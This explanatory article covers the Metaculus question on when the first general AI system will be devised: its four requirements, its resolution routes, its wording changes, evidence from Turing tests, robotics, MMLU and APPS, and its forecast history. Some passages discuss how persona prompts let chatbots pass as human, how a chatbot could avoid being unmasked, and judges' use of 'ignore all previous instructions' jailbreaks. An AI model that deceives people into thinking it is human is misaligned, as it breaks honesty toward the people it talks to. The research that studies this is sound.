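# The Metaculus Question on the Date of the First General AI System

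## The question, its wording and how its forecast is calculated

*When will the first general AI system be devised* is a public question on the forecasting website Metaculus, where it is number 5121. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, opened it on 23 August 2020. To qualify, a single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car, answer expert-level questions in dozens of fields and solve programming problems. On 6 December 2026, the median forecast was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters.

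People usually quote that date as the forecast for AGI, artificial general intelligence. The term has no agreed definition, and the question's title no longer contains it, although the page's web address still does. The forecasters are predicting when an AI system will pass the four-part test, as decided by the question's rules. An older and easier Metaculus question, number 3479, has almost the same title but covers "weakly general" AI, so question 5121 is often nicknamed "strong AGI". Plainer names for the two are the weakly general AI question and the general AI question, respectively.

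### Metaculus and the community prediction

According to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, which has been open to the public since 2015. Anyone can sign up and forecast. The main difference from a prediction market is that nobody buys shares or stakes money. Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that leaderboards, prizes, medals and the wish to be right motivate its users. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide its answer. Forecasters get their final scores only after the question is "resolved", meaning closed with an official answer.

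When the answer is a date, a forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the tool, which starts with one bell-shaped curve and has a slider that moves the peak and others that change the shape. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the answer falls between them. Forecasters can combine up to five curves and set the weight of each, so someone who thinks that progress will either produce general AI soon or stall for decades can use two. The upper end of the range is open, so a forecaster can also leave some probability for a date beyond the end of the scale or for the system never arriving. In February 2025, when the scale ended in December 2199, the combined forecast on the Metaculus page had 1.7% beyond that date.

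Metaculus calls the combined forecast the community prediction. To calculate it, the site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest (n = N), and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. It then combines the weighted forecasts into one distribution. The date people quote is the median of that distribution, the point with half the probability on either side. The page also shows the 25% and 75% points, which enclose the middle half of the probability.

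As a rule of thumb, about √N people have to forecast or update before the community prediction moves substantially, which is 44 people for 1,900 forecasters. Under the formula, if all 1,900 forecasts still stand, the newest sixty or so carry half of the total weight, and the newest 190 carry about nine tenths. The number of forecasters is therefore a poor guide to how many opinions shape the date on a given day. The formula uses only the order of the forecasts, so a forecast from 2021 loses weight because other people have forecast since, regardless of how much time has passed.

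Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default. It also hides the prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones.

### The easier question that came first

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* went up on 18 January 2020 under the name of a user called Anthony, presumably Aguirre. The text survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). It also has four requirements, and describes all of them as easy for a typical college-educated person:

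- reliably passing a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was on offer for a program that could pass as human in a text conversation;
- scoring at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to sort out (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?);
- matching the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
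- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and exploring all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Readers at the time objected that this was a long way from AGI. On 8 October 2020, Matthew van der Merwe commented under Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020), a post for the effective altruism community, that the criteria were quite different from any standard meaning of AGI and that nobody knew what share of the forecasters had read the fine print. Jacob Pfau agreed, though he thought most Metaculus users were used to watching for gaps of this kind. He also thought that without *Montezuma's Revenge* the question would be far from AGI. Linch, too, found the definition very different from the one the community typically had in mind.

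The wording that van der Merwe quoted in 2020 defined "an artificial general intelligence". In the later copy from Our World in Data, the same sentence defines an "AI system", which is a smaller claim, but the requirements are unchanged.

Pfau also said in that exchange that he was helping Barnett with a new question, most likely the one on general AI, and invited others to send in ideas during the feedback period.

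### The four requirements of the general AI question

The fullest copy of the criteria is on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, where a user set up a mirror of the Metaculus question. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the Metaculus page from 15 March 2026, which can be used to check part of Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The conversation and robotics requirements are the same in both, but the expertise requirement differs. The mirror is the source for the coding requirement and everything after it, so those passages are worth comparing with the live Metaculus page before quoting them.

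1. **Conversation.** The system can "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which the participants may send text, images and audio files, as they would in a messaging app. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions, of a kind that favours the human participants, and to unmask the machine. A single pass is enough, in this test or one sufficiently similar, as long as Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.
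2. **Robotics.** Given suitable actuators and human-readable instructions, the system can autonomously put together a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a racing car, in the version on sale around 2021, or an equivalent. The result has to be satisfactory. Again one demonstration, or a sufficiently similar one, will do.
3. **Expertise.** The system reaches a mean accuracy of at least 90% across all the tasks of MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The mirror adds a floor of 75% in every single subject.
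4. **Coding.** The system reaches at least 90% top-1 strict accuracy on the interview-level problems of APPS, a set of programming problems by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. Top-1 strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the one program that the model submits passes every test case. Generating many programs and picking the best does not count.

The human standard is higher than in the older question on weakly general AI. The tasks are ones that "at least some humans" can complete, whereas the older question used tasks that are easy for a typical graduate. However, the conversation requirement is looser than the word "reliably" suggests, because a single demonstration is enough and the question doesn't specify the number of judges or the share of them that the machine has to fool.

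All four abilities must belong to one "unified" system, a condition Barnett took from the older question. The system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an MMLU question, or report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. According to the question text, this condition is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, one per task, cobbled together to meet the list, and is not really a further test of introspection.

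### How an answer comes about

The Manifold text allows three routes to a resolution, and whichever comes first settles the matter:

- a direct demonstration of one system meeting all four requirements;
- a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet them;
- a majority vote of a special committee, made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith.

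Under the developers' route, the question could resolve without anyone outside a company having seen the system assemble the model car. The committee has a larger role than in the weakly general AI question, where the question's author and two experts vote only if people disagree about whether a system qualifies. In the general AI question, the committee's vote is a separate way to resolve the question and doesn't require a dispute.

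The question resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that the system qualifies comes much later. If a company presents a system in March and the committee votes in November that it meets the criteria, the question resolves to the day of the March presentation. The question may therefore still be open after the event people are forecasting has happened.

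### Changes to the text

The present criteria cannot all date from the day the question opened, officially 23 August 2020. Hendrycks and his colleagues published MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in 2021, so the expertise requirement must have been added at least a week or so after the opening, and the coding requirement at least four months after. Pfau's remark about the feedback period, made more than six weeks after the opening, would explain the addition of MMLU but not that of APPS, which must have been added in a later edit. It is unclear whether people were already forecasting on an earlier set of requirements by then.

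A second change made the question easier by removing the 75% minimum for every MMLU subject. Copies of the Metaculus page from February 2026 onwards require only a 90% mean on MMLU, while the Manifold mirror still listed the 75% minimum in April 2026. A system that scored 50% in one subject and 91% in each of the other 56 would have a mean of 90.3%, so it would meet the MMLU requirement on Metaculus but not the one on the mirror. The mirror is meant to resolve by the same criteria as the original, so its traders see a stricter requirement than the one that decides their market.

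Metaculus has also brought the closing date forward, from December 2199 (still on the page in October 2025) to January 2080. This affects the community prediction because, by default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast if the forecaster doesn't update or reaffirm it within a tenth of the question's lifetime. That period was almost 18 years under the old closing date, so no forecast could yet have lapsed. It is now just under six years, so forecasts from the autumn of 2020 would have begun to drop out in the second half of 2026, if the rule covers forecasts that old. The weighting had already reduced their influence to almost nothing, so the visible effect should be small.

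No known note dates or explains any of these changes. This is a little surprising, because Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens and typically records them in the question's text and comments. Its administrators can edit a question at any time, but they try not to change the resolution terms unless necessary. In the March 2026 copy from Longterm Wiki, the link for the Ferrari model leads to a web archive's snapshot of 9 January 2025, so somebody edited the criteria on or after that day, perhaps only to repair a dead link. Any explanation for the missing 75% floor is most likely among the nearly 700 comments under the question.

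## Checking each of the four requirements against existing systems

The expertise requirement is the easiest to confirm as met, since models from early 2025 already scored above 90% on MMLU. AI systems have passed as human in conversations of up to 15 minutes, an eighth of the required time. The best of the recent APPS coding scores discussed below is 77.5%, short of the required 90%, but it comes from a 2024 model and is a poor guide to what newer models can do. Assembling the model car is hard to compare with other robot demonstrations because the car has so many small parts.

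### Conversation: the two-hour Turing test

The closest evidence comes from two papers by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports five-minute tests, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026, adds 15-minute tests.

In each game, an interrogator chatted simultaneously with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then decided which was human. The chats were text only, with at most 300 characters per message. For the five-minute tests, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

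An interrogator guessing at random would pick the AI as the human half the time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% when the models had a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With a shorter prompt that only told them to convince the interrogator and gave some background, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. GPT-4o, which had only the shorter prompt, was picked in 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%. The shorter prompt probably explains much of GPT-4o's poor result, since interrogators in an earlier and easier test, who spoke to one partner at a time, took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

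The 15-minute version had 396 games, all with Prolific participants, who could not stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. It won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. The interrogators were still no better than chance against the two modern models, even with nearly three times as many messages.

Extra time may still make some difference. In the five-minute tests, LLaMa won 65% of its games against Prolific participants but only 45% against the students, who were better interrogators. The 15-minute test did not include students. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's share fell from 65% in the five-minute tests to 56% in the 15-minute test. That drop could easily be chance, but it is a reason for caution about a two-hour test.

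The required test is also harder in other respects. The third column below gives a later definition by Matthew Barnett, who wrote the general AI question. He wrote this definition for a separate Metaculus question, so it doesn't decide this one, but it specifies much of what the original wording leaves open.

| | General AI question | Longest test by Jones and Bergen | Barnett's later definition |
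|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 15 minutes | at least 2 consecutive hours |
| Media | text, images and audio files | text | any, provided that natural language is possible |
| Judges | told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine | ordinary members of the public | experts on current AI and the ways it fails |
| Pass mark | unspecified | interrogators do no better than chance | at least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants |

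Images and audio give a judge new ways to check a story. A judge could ask for a photo of the view from the window, then for a voice message an hour later, and look for contradictions. The system would have to fake both and keep them consistent.

The judges' methods matter too. In the five-minute tests, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. These tricks may not have caused the better results, since the people who used them may simply have been better interrogators. Expert judges would presumably know the tricks, though. Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to try tests of an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for accuracy.

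Barnett calls his version a "long, informed, adversarial" test. The human participants must also be experts, and must do their best to show that they are human. The pass mark becomes more lenient as human participants are added. With one, half the judges have to find the AI more human than that person, which is the same 50% threshold as in the three-party studies. With five, the AI passes if half the judges pick one of the humans as the most likely machine. Judges guessing at random among the six would identify the AI a sixth of the time, so it could pass even if they identified it three times as often as that.

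#### Would refusals give the machine away?

Some people object that any mainstream chatbot, however capable, would fail at once. A judge would only have to ask how to make chemical weapons, and the chatbot would give a stiff lecture about why it can't help.

A refusal alone is weak evidence that the speaker is a machine, because most people don't know how to make chemical weapons and would be wary of a stranger who asked. A lecture accompanying the refusal does sound like a machine, but a persona prompt can have the model brush off the request in character instead. Jones and Bergen consider such prompts legitimate because a model without any instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI, and because developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. In UC San Diego's article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls it "relatively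 easy" to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people.

That was in short chats, though, and a persona doesn't remove a model's training to refuse. In two hours, an expert could try dozens of requests near the limits of what chatbots will do and look for a pattern of refusals. A version with different training could avoid the pattern, but a developer would have to be willing to make it, and the same system would also have to meet the other three requirements. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to expect a delay between when a company could build a system that passes and when one takes the test.

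A capable model also has to avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have. When interrogators explained their choices, one of the most accurate reasons they gave was that the human partner had not known something. A judge could ask about an obscure chemical reaction, a Finnish poem and a point of tax law, and become suspicious if all three answers were good.

### Robotics: the model Ferrari

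The 312 T4 was Ferrari's 1979 Formula One car. The 1:8 scale model is a little over half a metre long. The link in Longterm Wiki's copy of the question leads to assembly guides from De Agostini. This publisher sells large models in instalments, each with parts and illustrated instructions. Such models typically have hundreds of metal and plastic pieces, many held together by tiny screws.

To build a model car, a robot has to match each loose part to a picture, pick it up, turn it the right way round and fasten it without bending or scratching anything. It also has to notice mistakes early, because later parts cover earlier ones. If the job takes 400 steps and the robot cannot correct its errors, it will finish fewer than one car in fifty when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about two in three at 99.9%. A robot that can spot a dropped screw and try again does not need such high reliability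 on the first attempt.

The wording sets no time limit and requires only one demonstration, so a team could presumably fail many times before succeeding. The robot could presumably also have hands designed for small parts. But it must work without remote control and have general abilities, so a factory machine programmed in advance with every movement for this one kit would not qualify.

Chenrui Tie and colleagues addressed the part about instructions in *Manual2Skill* (2025). In their system, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, uses the pictures in a furniture manual to identify which parts join together and in what order. Another model estimates how the pieces should fit together at each step, and planning software turns the result into robot movements. The system assembled several real pieces of IKEA furniture.

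This is good evidence that a robot can work from a manual made for people. It is much weaker evidence that one could build the model Ferrari, because simple furniture has few, large parts and tolerates a rough fit. Newer demonstrations can be compared with the Ferrari task in the same way, by looking at the number and size of the parts, how often a person stepped in, whether the video shows one continuous attempt, and whether the robot had practised on that model. The question's text does not forbid practice, but a robot that had learned to build only this car would show little general ability.

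### Expertise: 90% on MMLU

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported an MMLU score of 90.8% for its R1 model in January 2025, and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o fell just short of the threshold in 2024, with 88.7%. These scores are old, and current models should easily meet the requirement.

Published scores are often the share of all questions that a model gets right, so subjects with more questions count for more. The general AI question uses the mean across subjects, in which all 57 count equally. Professional law has 1,534 of the test's 14,042 questions, so it makes up about 11% of an overall score but under 2% of a mean across subjects. A model that is weak in law will therefore score higher on the mean across subjects. This difference can matter when a score is within a point or so of 90%, so it helps to check which measure the developer reported.

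The older wording required at least 75% in every subject, so one weak subject could make a model fail. A model that scores 92% in 56 subjects and 60% in the remaining one has a mean of 91.4%, so it passes now but would have failed under the older wording.

Errors in MMLU could easily produce a result like that. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of its questions by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some have a wrong answer in the key, while others are unclear or have more than one correct option. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors.

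The faulty questions don't prevent a model from reaching an overall mean of 90%. A model that lost the mark on every one of them could still score 93.5%, and would need to get about 96% of the sound questions right to reach 90%. But faulty questions in a single subject could have made a model fail the older requirement, which set a minimum for each subject. In the worst case, a perfect virologist would get the sound 43% of the virology questions right and do no better than guess on the rest, which have four options each, for a total of about 57%. Many faulty questions still have a usable answer, so the true ceiling is probably higher. Whatever the reason for dropping the minimum, the present requirement is a better measure of expertise in this respect.

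### Coding: 90% on APPS interview problems

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,000 problems collected from programming websites and sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. Interview problems are like those set in technical job interviews, and may require data structures such as trees and graphs. Half of the problems form the test set, which includes 3,000 at interview level. On the natural reading of the requirement, a system must solve at least 2,700 of these.

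The model reads a description of each problem in ordinary language and writes a Python program. Software runs the program on test cases, an average of 21 per problem, and compares the output with the expected answers. Under strict accuracy, a program must pass every test case to get credit. GPT-Neo, one of the models in the original study, passed about 10% of the test cases for interview problems but solved only 0.57% of the 3,000 problems, and GPT-3 solved one.

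The limit of one submission per problem also matters. OpenAI's early Codex model solved 4% of introductory problems with one try at each, and 25% with a thousand tries.

#### Published scores

*Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, reports that GPT-4 solved 55.0% of interview problems with CodeChain, a method in which the model revises its own code in modules. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports the highest of the recent scores, 77.5%, for GPT-4o in a framework where one agent wrote increasingly difficult tests and another improved the code. GPT-4o alone solved 43.5%. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports only 30.8% for a different arrangement, with a "tutor" and a "student".

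The studies used different models, prompts and amounts of computing, so their scores can't be read as a trend. Many also used only part of the test set. *LogitsCoder* (2026) uses 100 problems per level, and *Beyond Pairs* (2026) uses 1,000 drawn at random after filtering. In the study with the 77.5% result, the three rival methods score 43.5%, 52.2% and 65.2% on interview problems, which match 20, 24 and 30 correct answers out of 46. Their competition scores also fit a total of 46. If the new framework was tested on a similar number of problems, its score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

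Whether such a framework meets the top-1 condition is also debatable. It writes and tests several versions of a program, but it submits only one and doesn't see the hidden test cases. Under the original study's top-5 scoring, by contrast, a model got credit if any of five programs passed the hidden tests. A framework that checks its own work before submitting seems closer to a programmer with one attempt and would probably count, although the question's wording doesn't explicitly cover this case.

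The choice of models is the bigger limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *Beyond Pairs* trains a small model with four billion parameters, so neither result puts an upper limit on how well the leading models of late 2026 could do on the full 3,000 problems.

#### Faulty test cases

If a problem has too few test cases, an incorrect program can pass. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 problems with two test cases that GPT-Neo had apparently solved, and found that 8 of the programs were wrong. They considered the effect on scores small, since these were 8 out of nearly 900 problems with two test cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a study of a later coding system, also found that many incorrect programs passed the tests in APPS.

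Test cases that reject correct programs are the greater worry for a 90% threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that there were none, because the tests came from websites with many users, but that may be too optimistic. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes tasks in CodeContests, a similar collection, that have several correct outputs but a test that accepts only one. The original websites can use special checking programs for such tasks, which a copied list of expected outputs can't replace. *Beyond Pairs* keeps only 1,644 of the 5,000 training problems in APPS, filtering partly to make the automatic checks reliable and partly to remove problems that might have leaked into a model's training data.

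If the tests for more than one in ten interview problems rejected correct programs, even a perfect programmer could miss the threshold unless their programs happened to produce the expected output. A score of 85% from a very strong model would then be hard to interpret without manually checking the failures.

#### What newer coding tests can add

Scores on newer tests don't convert into APPS scores. On *DevBench* (2026), which covers code completion in six programming languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads with 43.5%. Plain GPT-4o has the same score on APPS interview problems, but that doesn't mean the two models are equally good. On *OJBench* (2025), which consists of competition problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 83% of the easy problems and 6% of the hard ones. It also did better in C++ (46%) than in Python (33%), the language that APPS requires.

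A model that scores well on harder problems probably has the skill for APPS. But those scores don't show how it would handle faulty test cases, and a 90% threshold leaves little room for failures caused by them. Prior exposure could raise a newer model's score, because the APPS problems and their solutions have been public since 2021 and the model may have seen many of them in training. The weakly general AI question limits how many SAT exams a system may have trained on, but the general AI question has no such rule for APPS or MMLU.

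## Deciding whether and when the question resolves

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve the question, so they must decide whether a system meets all four requirements and, if so, from what date. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and tries to follow a reasonable reading of the written text, so the wording should count for more than what Barnett intended or forecasters had in mind.

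### Is it one system?

The "unified" clause is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs, but its examples, such as explaining an answer or reporting progress on the car, describe behaviour rather than design. A system could do everything in the examples and still be a set of specialised programs.

Suppose a language model handles the conversation, MMLU and APPS, and calls a separate robot-control model to build the car. This arguably counts, because the text requires a single software system, which can contain more than one neural network. The two models work as a unit if the language model processes the instructions and camera images, directs the controller and detects mistakes. But if the controller can only assemble model kits, the clause arguably excludes it as a specialised part, even if the language model comments on its work.

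The answer should probably depend on how general the controller is and how closely the two models work together. A resolver could look for evidence that the robot can do unrelated jobs, or that the language model can spot a missing part and change the plan. A pair that does both would probably count. A controller that can only assemble model kits should fail in any case, because the robotics requirement specifies "general robotic capabilities".

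A company can't combine the results of separate systems, however. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Days later, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Whether or not the proof holds up, it is evidence about the internal model's abilities more than Astra's. Different versions of one model raise the same issue. A persona prompt doesn't change the model, but further training to make it chat like a person creates a new version, which should have to meet the other requirements too.

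Under a literal reading, a single network that a company trains for just these four tasks would probably count. It has no separate parts, so it isn't "cobbled together", and the text doesn't restrict training. But the clause also describes "a single system applicable to many problems", which this network might not be, so the stated purpose favours rejecting it.

Such a network would be hard to build, because the judges can spend two hours on any subject they like. The problem is more likely to arise with the weakly general AI question, where one of the four tasks is a single video game. One trader bet no on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement.

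### Which route applies?

The question resolves by whichever of the three routes comes first. These invented cases show where they could disagree.

| Invented case | Demonstration | Developers' statement | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company says that its system could meet all four requirements, but nobody runs the two-hour test | no | yes, if credible | could vote either way |
| A company announces "AGI" without mentioning these abilities | no | no | could accept other evidence |
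| Outside researchers put a system through all four tests successfully, and its developer makes no comment | yes | no | unnecessary |
| A system passes a two-hour test that the administrators consider badly designed | no | only with better evidence | unclear, because the requirement relies on the administrators' opinion of the test |

Under the question's text, a committee vote against a system wouldn't cancel a credible statement by its developers. But the text doesn't specify who judges whether the statement is credible. By default, the administrators would.

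The first case seems the most likely to cause a dispute. The company could argue that the criteria only require the system to be able to pass, and that accepting a developers' statement would add little if the company had to stage every test. However, while a company can easily measure an APPS score, it can hardly know what expert judges would notice in two hours without trying it. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, LLaMa did much better against one group of interrogators than against the other. A credible statement should therefore at least report long trials with skilled judges, as well as a finished model car.

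#### OpenAI's announcement in September 2026

OpenAI came close to testing this route when it launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When asked if this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

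Brockman speaks for the developer and sounded fairly confident, but his claim was different from the one needed to resolve the question. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without being able to pass as human or build a model car. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Huang's statement wouldn't count anyway, because Nvidia didn't develop Astra.

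The general AI question was still open three months later. For it to resolve, a company would have to say that one system has all four abilities, though it wouldn't have to mention Metaculus.

#### The committee

Barnett votes on the committee and chooses its other two members. The question's text refers to a system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria", so the members should apply the four requirements rather than vote on whether the system deserves to be called AGI.

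This arrangement would not fit the November 2024 version of Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Under these guidelines, authors should not give themselves or other users authority over the resolution, and should leave little room for discretion. The guidelines also exclude questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. The administrators would presumably still accept the committee's vote, since the question's text provides for it, and then enter the answer themselves.

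The text names no replacement for Barnett, which could matter because the question may stay open until 2080. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post for the effective altruism community, argues that the longer a question runs, the more time the world has to change in ways that make its criteria unclear. If Barnett were unavailable, the other two routes would remain.

### How much is left to judgement?

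To meet the conversation requirement, a system must be able to "reliably" pass the test, but one demonstration is accepted as proof. The simplest way to reconcile these conditions is to treat reliability as the required ability and the demonstration as sufficient evidence of it. Whether one demonstration is sufficient depends on the size of the test.

A system that fools an expert judge in one conversation out of five would have about a two-in-three chance of passing a test of one conversation with one judge at least once if its developer ran the test five times. If the test had 20 judges and the system had to fool at least ten, its chance of passing would be about 1 in 400 on a single attempt and little more than 1% over five attempts. These figures assume that the judges decide independently.

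The administrators can deal with this because they must consider the test well designed. They could insist on many judges and ask about unsuccessful attempts. In Barnett's later Turing test question, they also try to exclude tests with cheating or conflicts of interest. They have no such explicit power over the robotics demonstration, which only requires the robot to assemble the car "satisfactorily".

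The Turing test and robot assembly requirements also allow a "sufficiently similar" demonstration. A 110-minute test with expert judges, text, images and audio would probably qualify. A two-hour test without images or audio is harder to judge, because it removes some of the judges' best ways to check what a participant tells them. For the robot, a different model car with as many small parts should qualify, but flat-pack furniture probably shouldn't. The expertise and coding requirements don't allow similar demonstrations, so a system that scores 89% on APPS fails the coding requirement.

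The administrators have already had to interpret a vague test on the weakly general AI question, whose criteria refer to the Loebner Silver Prize. They noted that judges in earlier contests had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the test should be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. That interpretation isn't binding for the general AI question, but it would be odd to accept less informed judges for the harder question. A two-hour version of Jones and Bergen's tests with ordinary members of the public as judges would therefore probably not qualify.

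Some flexibility is useful, because tests and products disappear. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, in a very different format without judges, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the contest and resolved as "Ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a medal to win. Metaculus uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are too uncertain and "Annulled" when a key assumption turns out to be false. In both cases nobody gets a score. The general AI question is better protected, since an equivalent kit can replace the Ferrari kit if that is no longer sold.

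### Which date counts?

In an invented example, a company reports in a paper published on 10 March 2029 that a system has all four abilities. On 20 September the company demonstrates them in public. Some people dispute the conversation test, and the committee accepts the system on 15 February 2030.

The question resolves to 10 March 2029, the date of the first public description, more than eleven months before the decision. The exact time would be noon UTC, Metaculus's default when a question doesn't specify one.

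The date is less clear if the March paper covers only some of the abilities. The rule refers to the first public description of "the system (subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria) and its capabilities". If the paper doesn't mention robotics and the company first reveals that ability in September, the better answer is 20 September. Otherwise the question could resolve to a day when the system couldn't yet build the car. The same applies if the company retrains the system over the summer and only the new version can pass. The description doesn't need to include proof, as long as the system later turns out to qualify.

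The gap also affects scoring. A forecaster who watched the September demonstration could move all their probability to March and appear to have predicted the date. To prevent this sort of gaming, when a question resolves early, Metaculus awards points only for the time it was open and unresolved. Its guidelines also allow a question's closing date to be moved back to before the deciding event. But the general AI question's text doesn't specify whether forecasts made between March 2029 and February 2030 would count.

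### Could the question resolve too early or too late?

#### Too early

The requirements may be too easy to show when AI will be able to do most jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers advice organisation, objects that the requirements don't cover long projects or new scientific insights. An AI could therefore meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate research. The conversation lasts two hours, and the MMLU and APPS tasks are separate short problems, so none of them shows whether a system can run a project for a month, recover from its own mistakes and decide what to do next.

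Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* puts the probability at 76%, but this is very weak evidence. Only seven people have traded on the market, and its resolution depends mainly on whether its creator would find it absurd to call the winning system AGI.

One reply is that the four tasks have little in common, so a single system that can do all of them can probably do much else, and the judges can test many other abilities in conversation. This is a fair answer to the worry about narrow systems, but it doesn't address the ability to carry out long projects, which no two-hour conversation can test.

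The part of the objection about scientific insight now looks weaker. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers, so AI has begun to contribute to research, at least in mathematics, before any system has officially met the requirements.

#### Too late

80,000 Hours also makes the opposite complaint, that the requirements could be harder to meet than building an AI that does remote work or helps with research, because robotics lags behind other AI. The question could stay open for years after AI had transformed offices and laboratories, only because no robot could build the model car.

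The Turing test could have the same effect. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about the forecasts of a group called Samotsvety, notes that judges might still be able to recognise an AI long after it has become economically transformative. The commenter adds that an AI could also pass the test but have little economic effect, if regulation holds it back or it costs more than human workers. It is also possible that nobody will bother to organise a two-hour test with expert judges.

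The rules can largely make up for the lack of a staged test. The developers or the committee can decide without one whether a system qualifies, and the question then resolves to the date when the system was first described publicly, however long the decision takes. A model that a company keeps secret doesn't count until someone describes it publicly.

The rules can't correct for slow progress in robotics by backdating the resolution, because the question can't resolve until one system has all four abilities. It is reasonable to define a general AI as one that can work with its hands, as people do, but this makes the question a poor guide to when AI will transform work that needs only a computer.

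## Reading the forecast and its changes since 2020

A single date such as 15 April 2030 makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Earlier in 2026, when the median was 8 November 2030, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Anyone who quotes the forecast should also give the day they read it, because the median moved by more than three years during 2026.

The values below come from saved copies of the Metaculus page and from people who quoted it at the time. The Decoder's spring 2023 news report, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, gives two early values. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the value for October 2022. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives values for the start and end of 2025, and *When do experts think human-level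 AI will be created?* gives one for the middle of that year.

| Date of the forecast | Median | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | – | The Decoder, a year later |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | – | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | The Decoder |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | Wiblin |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038 | Metaculus |
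| July 2025 | 2033 | – | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| October 2025 | May 2033 | – | saved copy of the page |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | – | Wiblin |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – | saved copy of the page |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
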